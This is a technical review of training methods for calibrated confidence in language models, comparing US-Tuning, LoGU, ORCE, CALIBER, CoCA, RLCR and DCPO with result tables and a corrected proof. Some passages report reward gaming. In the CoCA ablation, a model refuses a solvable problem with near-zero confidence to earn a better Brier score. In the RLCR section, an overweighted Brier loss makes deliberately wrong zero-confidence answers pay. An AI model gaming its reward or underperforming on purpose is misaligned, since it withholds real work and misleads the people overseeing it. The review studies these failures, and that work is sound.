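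The label must describe the answer in the training text, but that answer doesn't have to come from the model being trained. *ConfTuner* includes a test in which Llama-3.1-8B learned to rate answers by OpenAI's GPT-4o. Its ratings had an average ECE of 0.097 and an AUROC of 0.628, compared with 0.164 and 0.595 for GPT-4o's own ratings. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) trains one model on the answers of many others. That model predicted correctness better than models trained only on their own answers, and it was no worse at judging other models' answers than its own.

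These results cast doubt on whether a model has special knowledge of its own errors. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) tested this with classifiers that predict whether a model's answer is right. Classifiers using the model's own internal states did only slightly better on factual questions than classifiers using a separate text-embedding model, and no better on mathematics. However, models often get the same questions right, so a test on all questions can hide an advantage that exists only on questions that one model gets right and another gets wrong.

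## Training answers and confidence in separate stages

A developer can also train answers and confidence in separate stages. The model then learns one thing at a time, and the developer can use the model from the first stage to make labels for the second. But if both stages update the same weights, the second can undo part of what the model learned in the first.

### What a second stage can protect or overwrite

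Let $L_1$ and $L_2$ be the losses of the two stages. The gradient $\nabla L$ is the direction in which a loss rises fastest. A second-stage step of size $\eta$, which moves the weights against $\nabla L_2$, changes the first-stage loss by about

$$\Delta L_1 \approx -\eta\, \nabla L_1 \cdot \nabla L_2.$$

The second stage also improves what the first stage taught if the two stages' gradients point in similar directions, and undoes it if they point in opposite directions. If the first stage ended at its lowest loss, its gradient there is zero, so the first few steps of the second stage do little harm. The harm then grows roughly with the square of the distance the weights move, so a short second stage overwrites less than a long one.

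Developers can further protect what the model learned in the first stage by mixing some of that stage's examples into the second, or by penalising the model for moving away from its first-stage outputs, as Kaplan and colleagues did to preserve known facts. Four recent methods order their stages differently, and their results depend heavily on the second stage's data and rewards.

### US-Tuning: judging the text first, then answering

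In *Know the Unknown*, Li, Tang and Yang (2024) train confidence first. Their method, US-Tuning, is for questions that a model must answer from a supplied text. A question counts as unknown if the text doesn't contain the answer, even if the model could answer it without the text.

The first stage uses ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions that break down into narrower ones, each with its own text. To make unknown questions, the researchers swapped the texts of related questions. For example, a question about the 1887 discovery of the photoelectric effect could come with a text about the 1905 theory. The model learns to write only "Sufficient" or "Insufficient" in one pass over 1,292 examples.

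The second stage restores the model's ability to answer by training it for five passes on 300 answerable questions from HotpotQA. The prompt includes an instruction to write "Not Provided" if the text is insufficient, but that is never the right response in this data, so the model could learn to ignore the instruction. Li, Tang and Yang therefore added other instructions that do change the right response, such as ones about tense, length or format. GPT-4 wrote the target answers and revised them until they followed every instruction.

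The test had 3,320 answerable and 3,320 unanswerable questions. Each cell gives the percentage of answerable questions the model got right, then the percentage of unanswerable questions on which it abstained.

| Model | Untrained | First stage only | First stage, then ordinary HotpotQA training | Both stages of US-Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 79.3 / 58.3 | 52.4 / 84.4 | 77.0 / 20.9 | 79.7 / 93.0 |
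| Mistral 7B | 85.1 / 63.0 | 77.5 / 75.8 | 87.1 / 52.4 | 87.3 / 75.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 86.1 / 74.1 | 76.1 / 86.2 | 91.3 / 20.8 | 87.6 / 81.2 |

The first stage alone made all three models abstain too often. The second stage restored their accuracy to at least its original level and kept most of the gain in abstention. On answerable questions, Llama 2's wrong answers fell from 8.5% to 1.4% and its abstentions rose from 12.2% to 18.9%, so the added abstentions mostly replaced wrong answers. The recovery was less complete for Gemma 3 12B, whose accuracy on answerable questions fell from 94.2% to 84.7% over the two stages.

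By contrast, when ordinary HotpotQA training followed the first stage, Llama 2 abstained on only 20.9% of unanswerable questions, far fewer than before any training. Forgetting alone can't explain this, because the same HotpotQA training without a first stage left the figure at 58.3%. Li, Tang and Yang suggest that the first stage had made the model less responsive to the instruction to abstain. The model still scored 66.7% when asked only to judge whether a text was sufficient, so it had kept some of this ability but did not use it when answering.

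Both stages were necessary, since the second stage alone gave Llama 2 84.8% accuracy but only 59.0% abstention. The two versions of the second stage used the same number of questions and passes, but only one had target answers that GPT-4 had written and revised, so the added instructions may not be the whole reason for the difference. The researchers also did not reverse the stages or mix their data in a single stage. US-Tuning beat several other methods, but those used different training data, and its first stage had already trained the model on the kind of mismatched text that appears in the test. That comparison therefore shows only that the whole method works on this task.

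### LoGU: expressing doubt first, then placing it

In a long answer such as a biography, some claims are right and others wrong, so one statement of doubt at the end isn't much help. *LoGU* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) trains models to express doubt about individual claims. It splits the confidence training itself into two stages, one to teach the model to express doubt at all and one to teach it to attach doubt to the right claims. In both stages, the training text includes the model's factual claims.

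They built the training data from the model's own answers:

1. GPT-4o splits each answer into single claims and checks them against Wikipedia or search results.
2. For a good version of the answer, it replaces wrong claims with statements such as "I am not sure when she was born" and keeps the right ones. For a bad version, it replaces right claims with doubt and keeps the wrong ones. The target in both is for about 20% of the claims to express doubt.
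3. GPT-4o joins the claims into fluent text.

The first stage is supervised fine-tuning on the good versions. The second uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of a better and a worse answer. The good version ranks above the original answer, which ranks above the bad version. For a better answer $y_w$ and a worse answer $y_l$, the loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_1(y_w)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_1(y_l)}\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},$$

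where $\pi$ is the probability under the model in training and $\pi_1$ the probability under the first-stage model. The loss falls as the better answer gains probability relative to the worse one, but the gain from widening the gap shrinks. The constant $\beta$ controls how far the model moves from the first stage. Yang and colleagues also updated only the attention layers, to leave the model's knowledge intact.

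The table gives the average number of right, wrong and uncertain claims per answer for Mistral-7B.

| Questions | Original model | After the supervised stage | After the preference stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 17.7 / 27.9 / – | 13.6 / 11.4 / 3.8 | 12.3 / 6.5 / 6.3 |
| LongFact (38 topics) | 28.4 / 4.6 / – | 24.9 / 3.2 / 3.3 | 21.8 / 2.1 / 5.4 |
| WildHallu (topics from real chats) | 20.8 / 8.3 / – | 21.9 / 5.7 / 2.4 | 18.9 / 3.5 / 4.5 |

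On biographies, the two stages together removed 21.4 wrong claims and 5.4 correct ones per answer. On LongFact, where the original model was already correct about 86% of the time, they removed only 2.5 wrong claims but 6.6 correct ones. The preference stage, which should make doubt more accurate, removed more correct claims than wrong ones on both LongFact and WildHallu.

Yang and colleagues tested whether the model's doubts were justified by turning each uncertain claim into a short question. They counted a doubt as justified if the model answered the question incorrectly. The preference stage raised the share of justified doubts in Mistral's answers from 77.1% to 80.7% on biographies, from 43.5% to 54.6% on LongFact and from 51.1% to 61.8% on WildHallu.

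To test whether the supervised stage was needed, they also trained Mistral and Llama3-8B with preferences alone. In all six comparisons, the share of justified doubts was 4 to 10 points lower than with both stages. The share of right claims among those stated as fact hardly depended on the supervised stage, and three of the six comparisons favoured preferences alone. The supervised stage therefore seems to help the model doubt the right claims, although the second stage was meant to teach that. But the two-stage models also had far more training, with three passes over about 38,000 extra examples, which may explain some of the benefit.

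### ORCE: fixing the answers first

In *ORCE*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) have the model answer a question first, then keep the question and answer fixed while they train it to state its confidence in the answer. They use several sampled answers to estimate how likely each one is to be right. They then use reinforcement learning to reward the model for stating higher confidence in answers that are more likely to be right.

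A reward that depends only on the order of confidence scores doesn't determine their values. If two answers have estimated chances of 80% and 30% of being correct, confidence scores of 95% and 90% are in the right order but are not calibrated, because both are too high. A ranking reward should therefore improve AUROC more reliably than ECE. On tests of reasoning and knowledge, *ORCE* reports improvements in both calibration and the detection of wrong answers, while largely preserving accuracy.

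As with ConfTuner, if the same weights produce answers and confidence, training confidence on fixed answer text can still change the model's later answers. ORCE's gains could come from the fixed answers, the sampled estimates or the ranking reward. To isolate the effect of fixing the answers, an experiment would have to compare ORCE with joint training that uses the same estimates and ranking reward.

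### CALIBER: early confidence first

Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, ask a reasoning model for its confidence twice, before it starts to reason and after it has answered. The early estimate concerns the model's chance of solving the problem, so its target is the success rate over 32 attempts. The later estimate concerns one particular answer, so its target is 1 or 0. If $s$ and $c$ are the early and later estimates, $\hat p$ is the success rate and $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, each attempt earns the reward

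$$R = y + f + \left[1 - (s - \hat p)^2\right] + \left[1 - (c - y)^2\right],$$

where $f$ is 1 if the response has the required format.

Using all these rewards from the start causes a problem. The training algorithm is a form of GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which compares the reward of each attempt with the average for the same question, so only differences between attempts affect the weights. Suppose half of the attempts are right, and the model gives an early estimate of 80% in most of them and 70% in a few. The attempts with 70% earn 0.05 more, because 0.7 is closer to the success rate of 0.5. But if the later estimate is always 80%, a right attempt earns 1.6 more than a wrong one. Success therefore affects the reward far more than early confidence does, and if every early estimate is 80%, the model gets no training signal about early confidence. Finlay and colleagues report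 that the early estimates collapsed to a few values and never recovered.

Their solution is a warm-up stage that rewards only early confidence and correct format. It takes 400 of the 500 training steps for a model with seven billion parameters (7B) and 100 for a 30B model. The researchers chose these lengths because the early estimates reliably covered a wide range by then. A related limitation is that reinforcement learning can only reward confidence values that the model writes. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) addresses this with CalibSFT, a method that shapes those values by supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning begins.

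Finlay and colleagues compared CALIBER with simplified versions of earlier methods on BigMathDigits, a set of mathematics problems with numerical answers. Each cell gives ECE, AUROC and accuracy.

| When the model states confidence, and the target | 7B | 30B |
|---|---|---|
| No confidence reward, correctness only | 0.211 / 0.502 / 78.9% | 0.162 / 0.528 / 83.3% |
| After answering, own outcome | 0.092 / 0.753 / 78.6% | 0.029 / 0.807 / 82.6% |
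| After answering, success rate | 0.079 / 0.793 / 79.3% | 0.039 / 0.787 / 82.7% |
| After answering, average of the two | 0.059 / 0.780 / 78.9% | 0.027 / 0.811 / 81.7% |
| Before reasoning, success rate | 0.070 / 0.681 / 80.1% | 0.023 / 0.508 / 82.8% |
| CALIBER (later estimate) | 0.028 / 0.806 / 78.0% | 0.022 / 0.797 / 81.7% |

All the runs started from the same checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) and used the same data, number of steps and number of attempts per question, so the comparison is much better controlled than those for US-Tuning and LoGU. CALIBER had the lowest ECE at both sizes, though its lead at 30B was tiny. It also had the lowest ECE on GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and TriviaQA at both sizes, but not on SimpleQA with the 30B model.

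However, unlike the other methods, CALIBER has both a second confidence statement and a warm-up, and Finlay and colleagues give no scores for it without the warm-up. The best evidence for the collapse is the 30B model that stated its confidence only before reasoning. Its AUROC was 0.508, close to chance, so its low ECE came from giving nearly every question the same confidence.

The warm-up did not give the 30B model a useful early estimate either. After CALIBER training, its early confidence averaged 93.6% on problems it later solved and 91.2% on those it got wrong. On SimpleQA, both averages were about 88%, although the model answered only 5% of the questions correctly. The 7B model's early estimates were more informative, averaging 78.5% on the BigMathDigits problems it solved and 62.6% on those it got wrong. The 7B model had a longer warm-up and only 100 steps of training on all the rewards,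 compared with 400 for the 30B model. The longer second stage may have overwritten what the 30B model learned in the first, but the models also differ in size and design.

Another experiment swapped the targets of the two estimates. This barely changed the 7B model's ECE on BigMathDigits (0.024 compared with 0.028) but raised the 30B model's from 0.022 to 0.087. Finlay and colleagues attribute the difference to the mismatch between estimate and target. But the swapped version had a 400-step first stage, apparently at both sizes, and that stage also rewarded correct answers. For the 30B model, the experiment therefore changed the schedule as well as the targets.

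### Do confidence labels have to keep up with the model?

*Confidence Before Answering* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) objects to confidence labels that developers make once and never update, because they become outdated if the model is trained further. LoGU can have the same problem because its preference pairs come from the original model, which the supervised stage has since changed.

CoCA instead trains answers and confidence together by reinforcement learning. The model states its confidence, then answers. At each training step, it attempts a question several times, and the share of right answers becomes the confidence target. If the model improves from 4 right answers in 16 to 12 in 16, the target rises from 25% to 75% without any relabelling. The confidence tokens get a Brier-style reward, and the answer tokens get a reward for correctness. CoCA scales the two rewards separately, so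 a small difference in confidence rewards can still affect training. This may avoid the collapse that CALIBER's warm-up is meant to prevent. DCPO, the method in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), also uses the success rate within a group of attempts.

Li, Wu and colleagues compared CoCA with two predictors trained on frozen labels: a probe on the model's internal states and a separate small language model given only the question. Both rated a model that had already been trained for accuracy. The design implies that the labels described this finished model. If so, they never went out of date, and the comparison doesn't test the effect of stale labels.

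The results also point to another cause. The probe's main weakness was transfer to new kinds of question, a common problem for predictors trained after the model itself. All the reinforcement learning was on mathematics, so the answering model probably changed most there, and stale labels should do the most harm there. Yet on the two larger mathematics tests, GSM8K and MATH-500, the probe had a lower ECE than CoCA in five of six comparisons across three sizes of Qwen2.5, though CoCA had the higher AUROC in four, with one tie. On code and factual questions, which were absent from training, CoCA had the higher AUROC in 11 of 12 comparisons and the lower ECE in eight.

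In eight of nine comparisons, CoCA's answers were also worse than those of the model trained only for accuracy, usually by one to three points. For the smallest model, accuracy on code fell from 57.2% to 46.7%. A direct test of stale labels would be to train CoCA twice with the same data and number of steps, once with success rates measured before training and once with current ones.

In the same paper, Li, Wu and colleagues tested separate stages by training Qwen2.5-7B for one pass on correctness and then one pass on the confidence reward alone. In the second stage the confidence reward rose, but the responses became very short. When asked for the $x$ that makes the vectors (2, 1) and (x, −1) parallel, which is −2, the model stated a confidence of 0.003 and replied that it needed more context. Such a refusal earns a nearly perfect Brier score, and the second stage no longer rewarded right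 answers.

Li, Wu and colleagues conclude that the two abilities should be trained together. But the model could exploit the reward only because its answers could still change, which changed the confidence target. ORCE prevents this by keeping the answers fixed, so a later refusal can't change whether an earlier answer was right. CALIBER's warm-up resembles the failed stage more closely, because it also rewards confidence without rewarding correctness. Yet after 400 warm-up steps and 100 steps with all the rewards, the 7B model got 78.0% of the BigMathDigits problems right, up slightly from 76.1% before training. CALIBER's format reward may have discouraged refusals by requiring an answer that a program can extract, or the last 100 steps may have restored any accuracy lost earlier.

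The failed run also trained for two passes in total, four times as long as the CoCA runs in the paper's other ablation. CoCA's objective does not penalize moving away from an earlier model. Repeating the second stage with the correctness reward kept would show whether the order of training or the missing reward caused the failure.

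## One reward or two in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can also train answers and confidence together throughout training. The developer must decide how to combine a reward for right answers with a reward for accurate confidence. RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), which Damani and colleagues introduced, applies the sum of the two rewards to the whole response. DCPO (decoupled calibration policy optimisation), the method in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, applies each reward only to its own part of the response. The case for DCPO rests on a proof that training for accuracy conflicts with training for calibration when a model is overconfident, and on stronger evidence from experiments in which RLCR gave worse answers.

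### How group-based reinforcement learning works

Like CALIBER, both methods build on GRPO, which compares several responses to the same question. If response $i$ earns the reward $r_i$, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma},$$

where $\bar r$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training makes the tokens of a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, with a limit on how far one update can go. The older method PPO needs a second model to predict rewards. GRPO does without one, as *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) explains, because the group average takes its place.

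Suppose a model gets six of eight responses right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The advantage is then 0.58 for each right response and −1.73 for each wrong one.

The advantage applies to every token in the response, including any confidence statement. Suppose the model wrote "90%" in five of the right responses and one of the wrong ones, and "60%" in the other two. The advantages of the "90%" statements add up to about 1.15 and those of the "60%" statements to about −1.15, so training makes "90%" more likely. The reward does not depend on the stated number, but as long as higher confidence tends to go with right answers, rewarding right answers also raises confidence, and nothing in the reward limits how high it can go.

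### When only correctness counts

Damani and colleagues give another reason for overconfidence. When the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, a lucky guess scores the same as a well-founded answer, and "I don't know" scores no better than a confident error. A model that maximises this reward should therefore always guess.

The probabilities of whole responses can also become more extreme. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) notes that this kind of training can put much of the probability on single outputs. The reward allows this but doesn't require it. If two different solutions are both right, a model that gives each a probability of 50% earns as much as one that gives a single solution 100%. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* presents a proof that the best possible model gives one right response a probability of 100%, but the proof doesn't establish this, and the paper acknowledges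 in its appendix that any mixture of right responses is optimal.

The table shows how several models changed when researchers rewarded only correctness. Each cell gives the figure before training, then the figure after. The Qwen2.5-7B results come from Damani and colleagues, the Qwen3-8B results from *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, and the Qwen3-4B results from *Know When You're Wrong*. The first two papers used the confidence the model stated. *Know When You're Wrong* used token probabilities, either of the answer options or of "Yes" when researchers asked the model whether the answer was correct.

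| Model and test questions | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained and tested on HotpotQA | 39.7% / 63.0% | 0.53 / 0.37 | 0.54 / 0.50 |
| The same model on six other question sets | 53.3% / 53.9% | 0.40 / 0.46 | 0.54 / 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained and tested on mathematics | 56.1% / 72.9% | 0.39 / 0.26 | 0.56 / 0.47 |
| The same model on five other question sets | 47.8% / 52.5% | 0.45 / 0.49 | 0.53 / 0.52 |
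| Qwen3-8B, trained and tested on mathematics | 46.4% / 57.4% | 0.435 / 0.372 | 0.609 / 0.532 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained and tested on seven tasks | 78.2% / 80.6% | 0.163 / 0.135 | 0.806 / 0.809 |

ECE fell in all four rows where the test resembled the training and rose in the two where it did not. Confidence rose during training. Qwen3-8B's average confidence on AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems, went from about 0.88 to over 0.98. But accuracy on familiar kinds of question rose by more, which narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy. On unfamiliar questions accuracy hardly changed, so the extra confidence made calibration worse.

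Both 2026 papers describe their results more strongly than this. The abstract of *Know When You're Wrong* says that GRPO makes confidence less reliable, but ECE and AUROC both improved slightly in the paper's experiment. The experiment is also a weak test because Qwen3-4B had already been trained with GRPO. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* relies on "positive calibration error", which counts only groups of answers whose confidence exceeds their accuracy. This measure rose from 0.312 to 0.362 for the probability of the whole response but fell from 0.426 to 0.363 for stated confidence. By the paper's formula, it can never exceed the ECE, yet the paper reports an ECE of 0.248 alongside the 0.362. The researchers probably averaged over only the overconfident groups. If so, the figure can rise even when total overconfidence falls.

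AUROC fell in five of the six rows, so the models also became slightly worse at distinguishing their right answers from their wrong ones. Even this isn't certain, because Ni, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Experience, Separate Learning*, trained the same Qwen3-8B on the same collection of problems, and the AUROC of its stated confidence on AIME24 rose from 0.587 to 0.877. Average confidence on AIME24 had little room to rise, since it was 97% before training and 96% afterwards.

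The clearest evidence that the choice of reward affects overconfidence comes from Tan and colleagues, who trained three small models with a range of rewards. Rewarding only correctness generally left the models more overconfident than using rewards that also depended on stated confidence.

### RLCR: one reward for both

In RLCR the model reasons, answers, writes an analysis of what it might have got wrong, and states its confidence $q$. With $y = 1$ for a right answer and $y = 0$ for a wrong one, the whole response earns

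$$R = y - (q - y)^2.$$

A right answer at 90% confidence earns a reward of 0.99, and a wrong one earns −0.81. At 10% confidence, a right answer earns 0.19 and a wrong one earns −0.01.

Damani and colleagues prove that adding the correctness reward removes the incentive to give deliberately wrong answers with 0% confidence. If an answer has a chance $p$ of being right, its expected reward is

$$p - \left[(q-p)^2 + p(1-p)\right] = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

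For any given answer, the best confidence is $q = p$. The expected reward is then $p^2$, which rises with $p$, so the best answer is the one most likely to be right.

If the Brier loss counts $k$ times as much as correctness, the expected reward at the best confidence is $(1-k)p + kp^2$. For $k = 2$ this is negative whenever $p$ is between zero and one half, so on such questions a model gets a higher expected reward by deliberately giving a wrong answer with zero confidence, for which the reward is zero. Tan and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-3B on a version of HotpotQA in which some questions lack the paragraphs needed to answer them. The table shows accuracy by difficulty.

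| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus Brier loss (RLCR's reward) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier loss | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Brier loss only | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With the double weight, the model lost more than half of its right answers on the hard questions but only about a sixth on the easy ones, as the formula predicts. But the effect depends on the data. The same reward did almost no harm on one set of mathematics problems and reduced accuracy to nearly zero on another. Replacing the Brier loss with a logarithmic score causes a similar problem at any fixed weight, because the logarithmic penalty has no upper limit. Tan and colleagues could avoid this by giving the score a small weight.

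Even with equal weights, RLCR changes how much the model gains from better answers. When only correctness is rewarded, raising the chance of success by ten percentage points always adds 0.10 to the expected reward. Under RLCR, going from 10% to 20% adds only 0.03, while going from 80% to 90% adds 0.17. The reward still favours the right answer on all questions, but only weakly on hard ones. Across four datasets and several levels of difficulty, Qwen2.5-3B was less accurate with RLCR's reward than with correctness alone in nine of ten comparisons, though never by more than 2.1 points.

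Damani and colleagues found a similarly small downside with Qwen2.5-7B. Each cell in the table gives the result for the correctness-only model first, then the result for RLCR from the same experiments.

| Training and test questions | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained and tested on HotpotQA | 63.0% / 62.1% | 0.37 / 0.03 | 0.50 / 0.69 |
| Trained on HotpotQA, six other sets | 53.9% / 56.2% | 0.46 / 0.21 | 0.50 / 0.68 |
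| Trained and tested on mathematics | 72.9% / 72.7% | 0.26 / 0.10 | 0.47 / 0.67 |
| Trained on mathematics, five other sets | 52.5% / 50.9% | 0.49 / 0.25 | 0.52 / 0.60 |

Calibration improved greatly in every row, and accuracy changed by at most 2.3 points. But an ECE of 0.21 or 0.25 on unfamiliar questions is still high. On mathematics, a second seven-billion-parameter model, trained just to rate the correctness-only model's answers, had the same ECE as RLCR and a better AUROC (0.78 against 0.67).

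Most of the improvement came from the reward rather than the written analysis. When Damani and colleagues told the RLCR model to skip the analysis on HotpotQA, its ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.09 and its responses were less than half as long. When they asked the correctness-only model to write the same kind of analysis, its ECE fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

### DCPO: two rewards and a mask

DCPO starts from the view that RLCR's single reward lets confidence learning interfere with answer learning. It separates the two as follows:

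1. The model writes an answer block, with its reasoning and final answer, then a special marker and a confidence block containing a number from 0 to 1.
2. The answer block earns a reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The confidence block earns $-|q - t|$, where the target $t$ is halfway between the outcome of that response and the success rate of the group. If six out of eight responses are right, the target is 0.875 after a right answer and 0.375 after a wrong one. A response in the wrong format gets a penalty of 1.
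4. The algorithm normalises each reward separately within the group, which gives every response an answer advantage and a confidence advantage.
5. Masks apply the answer advantage only to the tokens of the answer block and the confidence advantage only to those of the confidence block.

The next table shows both methods applied to a group of four responses, three of which are correct. Both calculations divide by the standard deviation so that the comparison is fair, although Damani and colleagues left out that division.

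| Answer | Stated confidence | RLCR, all tokens | DCPO, answer tokens | DCPO, confidence tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 90% | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.90 |
| Right | 90% | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.90 |
| Right | 60% | 0.44 | 0.58 | −0.30 |
| Wrong | 90% | −1.73 | −1.73 | −1.51 |

In the third response, the stated confidence of "60%" was too low. DCPO makes it less likely, but RLCR makes it more likely because the answer was right. Over many responses this does not bias RLCR, since "90%" still gets a higher reward than "60%" after a right answer. The separate advantage therefore mainly removes noise that the answers add to the training of the confidence tokens.

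Separating the rewards changes what the model learns from the answer tokens. RLCR gives the right answer with 60% confidence, including its reasoning, a smaller advantage than the other two right answers. DCPO gives all three the same advantage. It also keeps the incentive to solve hard questions as strong as in ordinary GRPO, because the confidence reward can't reduce it.

### What separating the rewards achieved

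*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* compares the methods on five sets of mathematics problems (MATH-500 and two years each of the AIME and AMC competitions) and three sets of programming tasks. Each cell gives average accuracy and ECE. For Qwen3-8B on mathematics, the GRPO column gives results for the model when it answers without stating its confidence, and the ECE is calculated from the probability of its response.

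| Model and tasks | GRPO, correctness only | RLCR | DCPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 60.4% / 0.248 | 56.5% / 0.139 | 60.8% / 0.128 |
| Qwen3-14B, mathematics | 64.3% / 0.217 | 59.8% / 0.140 | 64.5% / 0.135 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 14.1% / 0.550 | 10.6% / 0.334 | 14.1% / 0.315 |
| Qwen3-8B, programming | 51.4% / 0.287 | 48.2% / 0.186 | 51.5% / 0.175 |

DCPO matched the accuracy of ordinary GRPO in every row, while RLCR was three to five points less accurate. DCPO and RLCR never differed by more than 0.02 in ECE. Separating the rewards therefore preserved accuracy but did little for calibration. Ni and colleagues reran both methods to compare them with one that uses separate parameters for confidence. DCPO was again about five points more accurate than RLCR, but its ECE was worse (0.139 against 0.105).

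On mathematics, RLCR lost more accuracy on harder test sets. Qwen3-8B trained with RLCR scored below the 60.4% model by 0.2 points on MATH-500, 1.1 and 3.4 on the two AMC sets, and 9.7 and 5.1 on the two AIME sets. This is consistent with RLCR's reward giving too little incentive to solve hard problems. But each AIME set has only 30 problems, so 9.7 points is about three problems, and the paper doesn't report how much results vary between training runs.

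Part of RLCR's apparent loss may also come from simply asking the model to state its confidence. When the researchers asked the GRPO-trained Qwen3-8B to do so, its accuracy fell from 60.4% to 57.4% without any further training. Ni and colleagues saw the same effect in their own GRPO model, with accuracy falling from 86.0% to 85.2% on MATH-500, from 47.3% to 43.0% on AIME24 and from 34.7% to 33.0% on AIME25. Compared with 57.4%, RLCR's 56.5% is a loss of less than one point. However, this comparison favours RLCR, because only the RLCR model was trained to state its confidence. The missing control is a model that states its confidence throughout training but is rewarded only for correctness.

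The experiment that isolates separation best is an ablation, in which the researchers removed one part of DCPO at a time. These are the averages for Qwen3-8B on mathematics:

| Version | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Full DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |
| Without separate optimisation | 57.3% | 0.258 |
| Confidence target: group success rate only | 60.5% | 0.209 |
| Confidence target: outcome of each response only | 58.7% | 0.138 |

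Without separation, accuracy fell by 3.5 points and the ECE doubled. The drop in accuracy is consistent with the comparison with RLCR. The ECE probably rose because DCPO's particular confidence reward works badly as part of a sum. Using one reward doesn't raise the ECE this much in general, since RLCR also uses one and reached 0.139.

The separation may not be complete. The last two rows change only the target for the confidence tokens, which should not affect the answers if the masks keep answer training and confidence training apart. Yet in a finer series of tests with five mixtures of the two targets, accuracy ranged from 58.7% to 61.1%. Either confidence learning still affects the answers through shared parameters, or accuracy varies by a couple of points from run to run. If accuracy does vary that much between runs, some of the 3.5-point gain from separation could also be chance, though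 probably not all of it, because DCPO beat RLCR in all four rows of the main comparison.

### Do accuracy and calibration conflict?

The theoretical argument for DCPO is a proof that raising an overconfident model's accuracy and improving its calibration require moving it in opposed directions. If this were true, a single reward for both would always compromise between them.

Take a single question. Let $R$ be 1 for a right response and 0 for a wrong one, and let $f$ be the confidence attached to each response. The model's accuracy $r$ is the average of $R$, and its mean confidence $c$ is the average of $f$. With squared loss, the calibration objective is $J = -(c-r)^2$, and its gradient is

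$$\nabla J = -2(c-r)(\nabla c - \nabla r).$$

The proof keeps $\nabla c$ but leaves out $\nabla r$, so it treats accuracy as a fixed target. But the paper defines the target as the model's current accuracy, which training is meant to change.

To compare directions, the proof uses an inner product that is positive if two objectives agree and negative if they conflict. It adjusts for how strongly each parameter affects the model's probabilities, so that the product of $\nabla r$ with $\nabla c$ is the covariance $\mathrm{Cov}(R,f)$, and the product of $\nabla r$ with itself is the variance $\mathrm{Var}(R)$. With a fixed target, the inner product of the accuracy and calibration gradients is

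$$-2(c-r)\,\mathrm{Cov}(R,f).$$

This is negative for an overconfident model whose right answers have higher confidence than its wrong ones, which is the conflict that the paper reports. The following correction is this reference's own. Restoring the missing term gives

$$2(c-r)\left[\mathrm{Var}(R) - \mathrm{Cov}(R,f)\right].$$

Let $f_1$ be the mean confidence of right responses and $f_0$ that of wrong ones. Then $\mathrm{Var}(R) = r(1-r)$ and $\mathrm{Cov}(R,f) = r(1-r)(f_1 - f_0)$, so the inner product equals

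$$2(c-r)\,r(1-r)\,(1 - f_1 + f_0).$$

Confidence lies between 0 and 1, so $f_1 - f_0$ can't exceed 1 and the last factor can't be negative. For an overconfident model, $c - r$ is positive, so the whole expression is never negative. The sign is the same for the absolute error that DCPO uses.

Suppose that half the responses are right, with 90% confidence after right answers and 80% after wrong ones. With a fixed target, the inner product is −0.0175, a slight conflict. With the moving target, it is 0.1575, a clear agreement, because a model that is 85% confident and 50% accurate becomes better calibrated if its accuracy rises. An underconfident model does face a conflict, because higher accuracy widens the gap between its confidence and its accuracy.

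By the same algebra, training with correctness as the only reward changes the gap $c - r$ in proportion to $\mathrm{Cov}(R,f) - \mathrm{Var}(R)$, which is never positive, so it should reduce overconfidence on the questions used in training. This fits the measurements above, in which ECE fell on familiar kinds of question and rose only on unfamiliar ones.

Both versions of the calculation assume that training can change the probability of each response independently. In a real network, an update for one question also changes the responses to others, which can create conflicts. The correction removes the proof that a conflict is unavoidable, but it doesn't show that joint training is harmless.

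RLCR's loss also differs from the one in the proof because it compares each response's confidence with that response's own outcome. If confidence is always $f_1$ after right answers and $f_0$ after wrong ones, the Brier loss favours right answers when $f_1 + f_0$ is above 1 and wrong answers when it is below 1. An overconfident model, with a sum above 1, therefore gets an extra push towards right answers. When the model states low confidence, the Brier loss works against the correctness reward, although the correctness reward is large enough to outweigh it. Because of this conflict, RLCR's loss of accuracy on the hardest problems could be real even though the paper's explanation for it is wrong.

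Not every joint method loses accuracy. *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) trains answers and confidence together, with a reward based on how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. In tests on the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Math, the method was at least as accurate as GRPO, and calibration did not get worse.

### The best confidence under DCPO's reward

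*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* states in a second theorem that, with separate training, the best average confidence for a question equals the model's success rate. The theorem assumes a strictly proper scoring rule, but DCPO rewards confidence by absolute error, which is not strictly proper.

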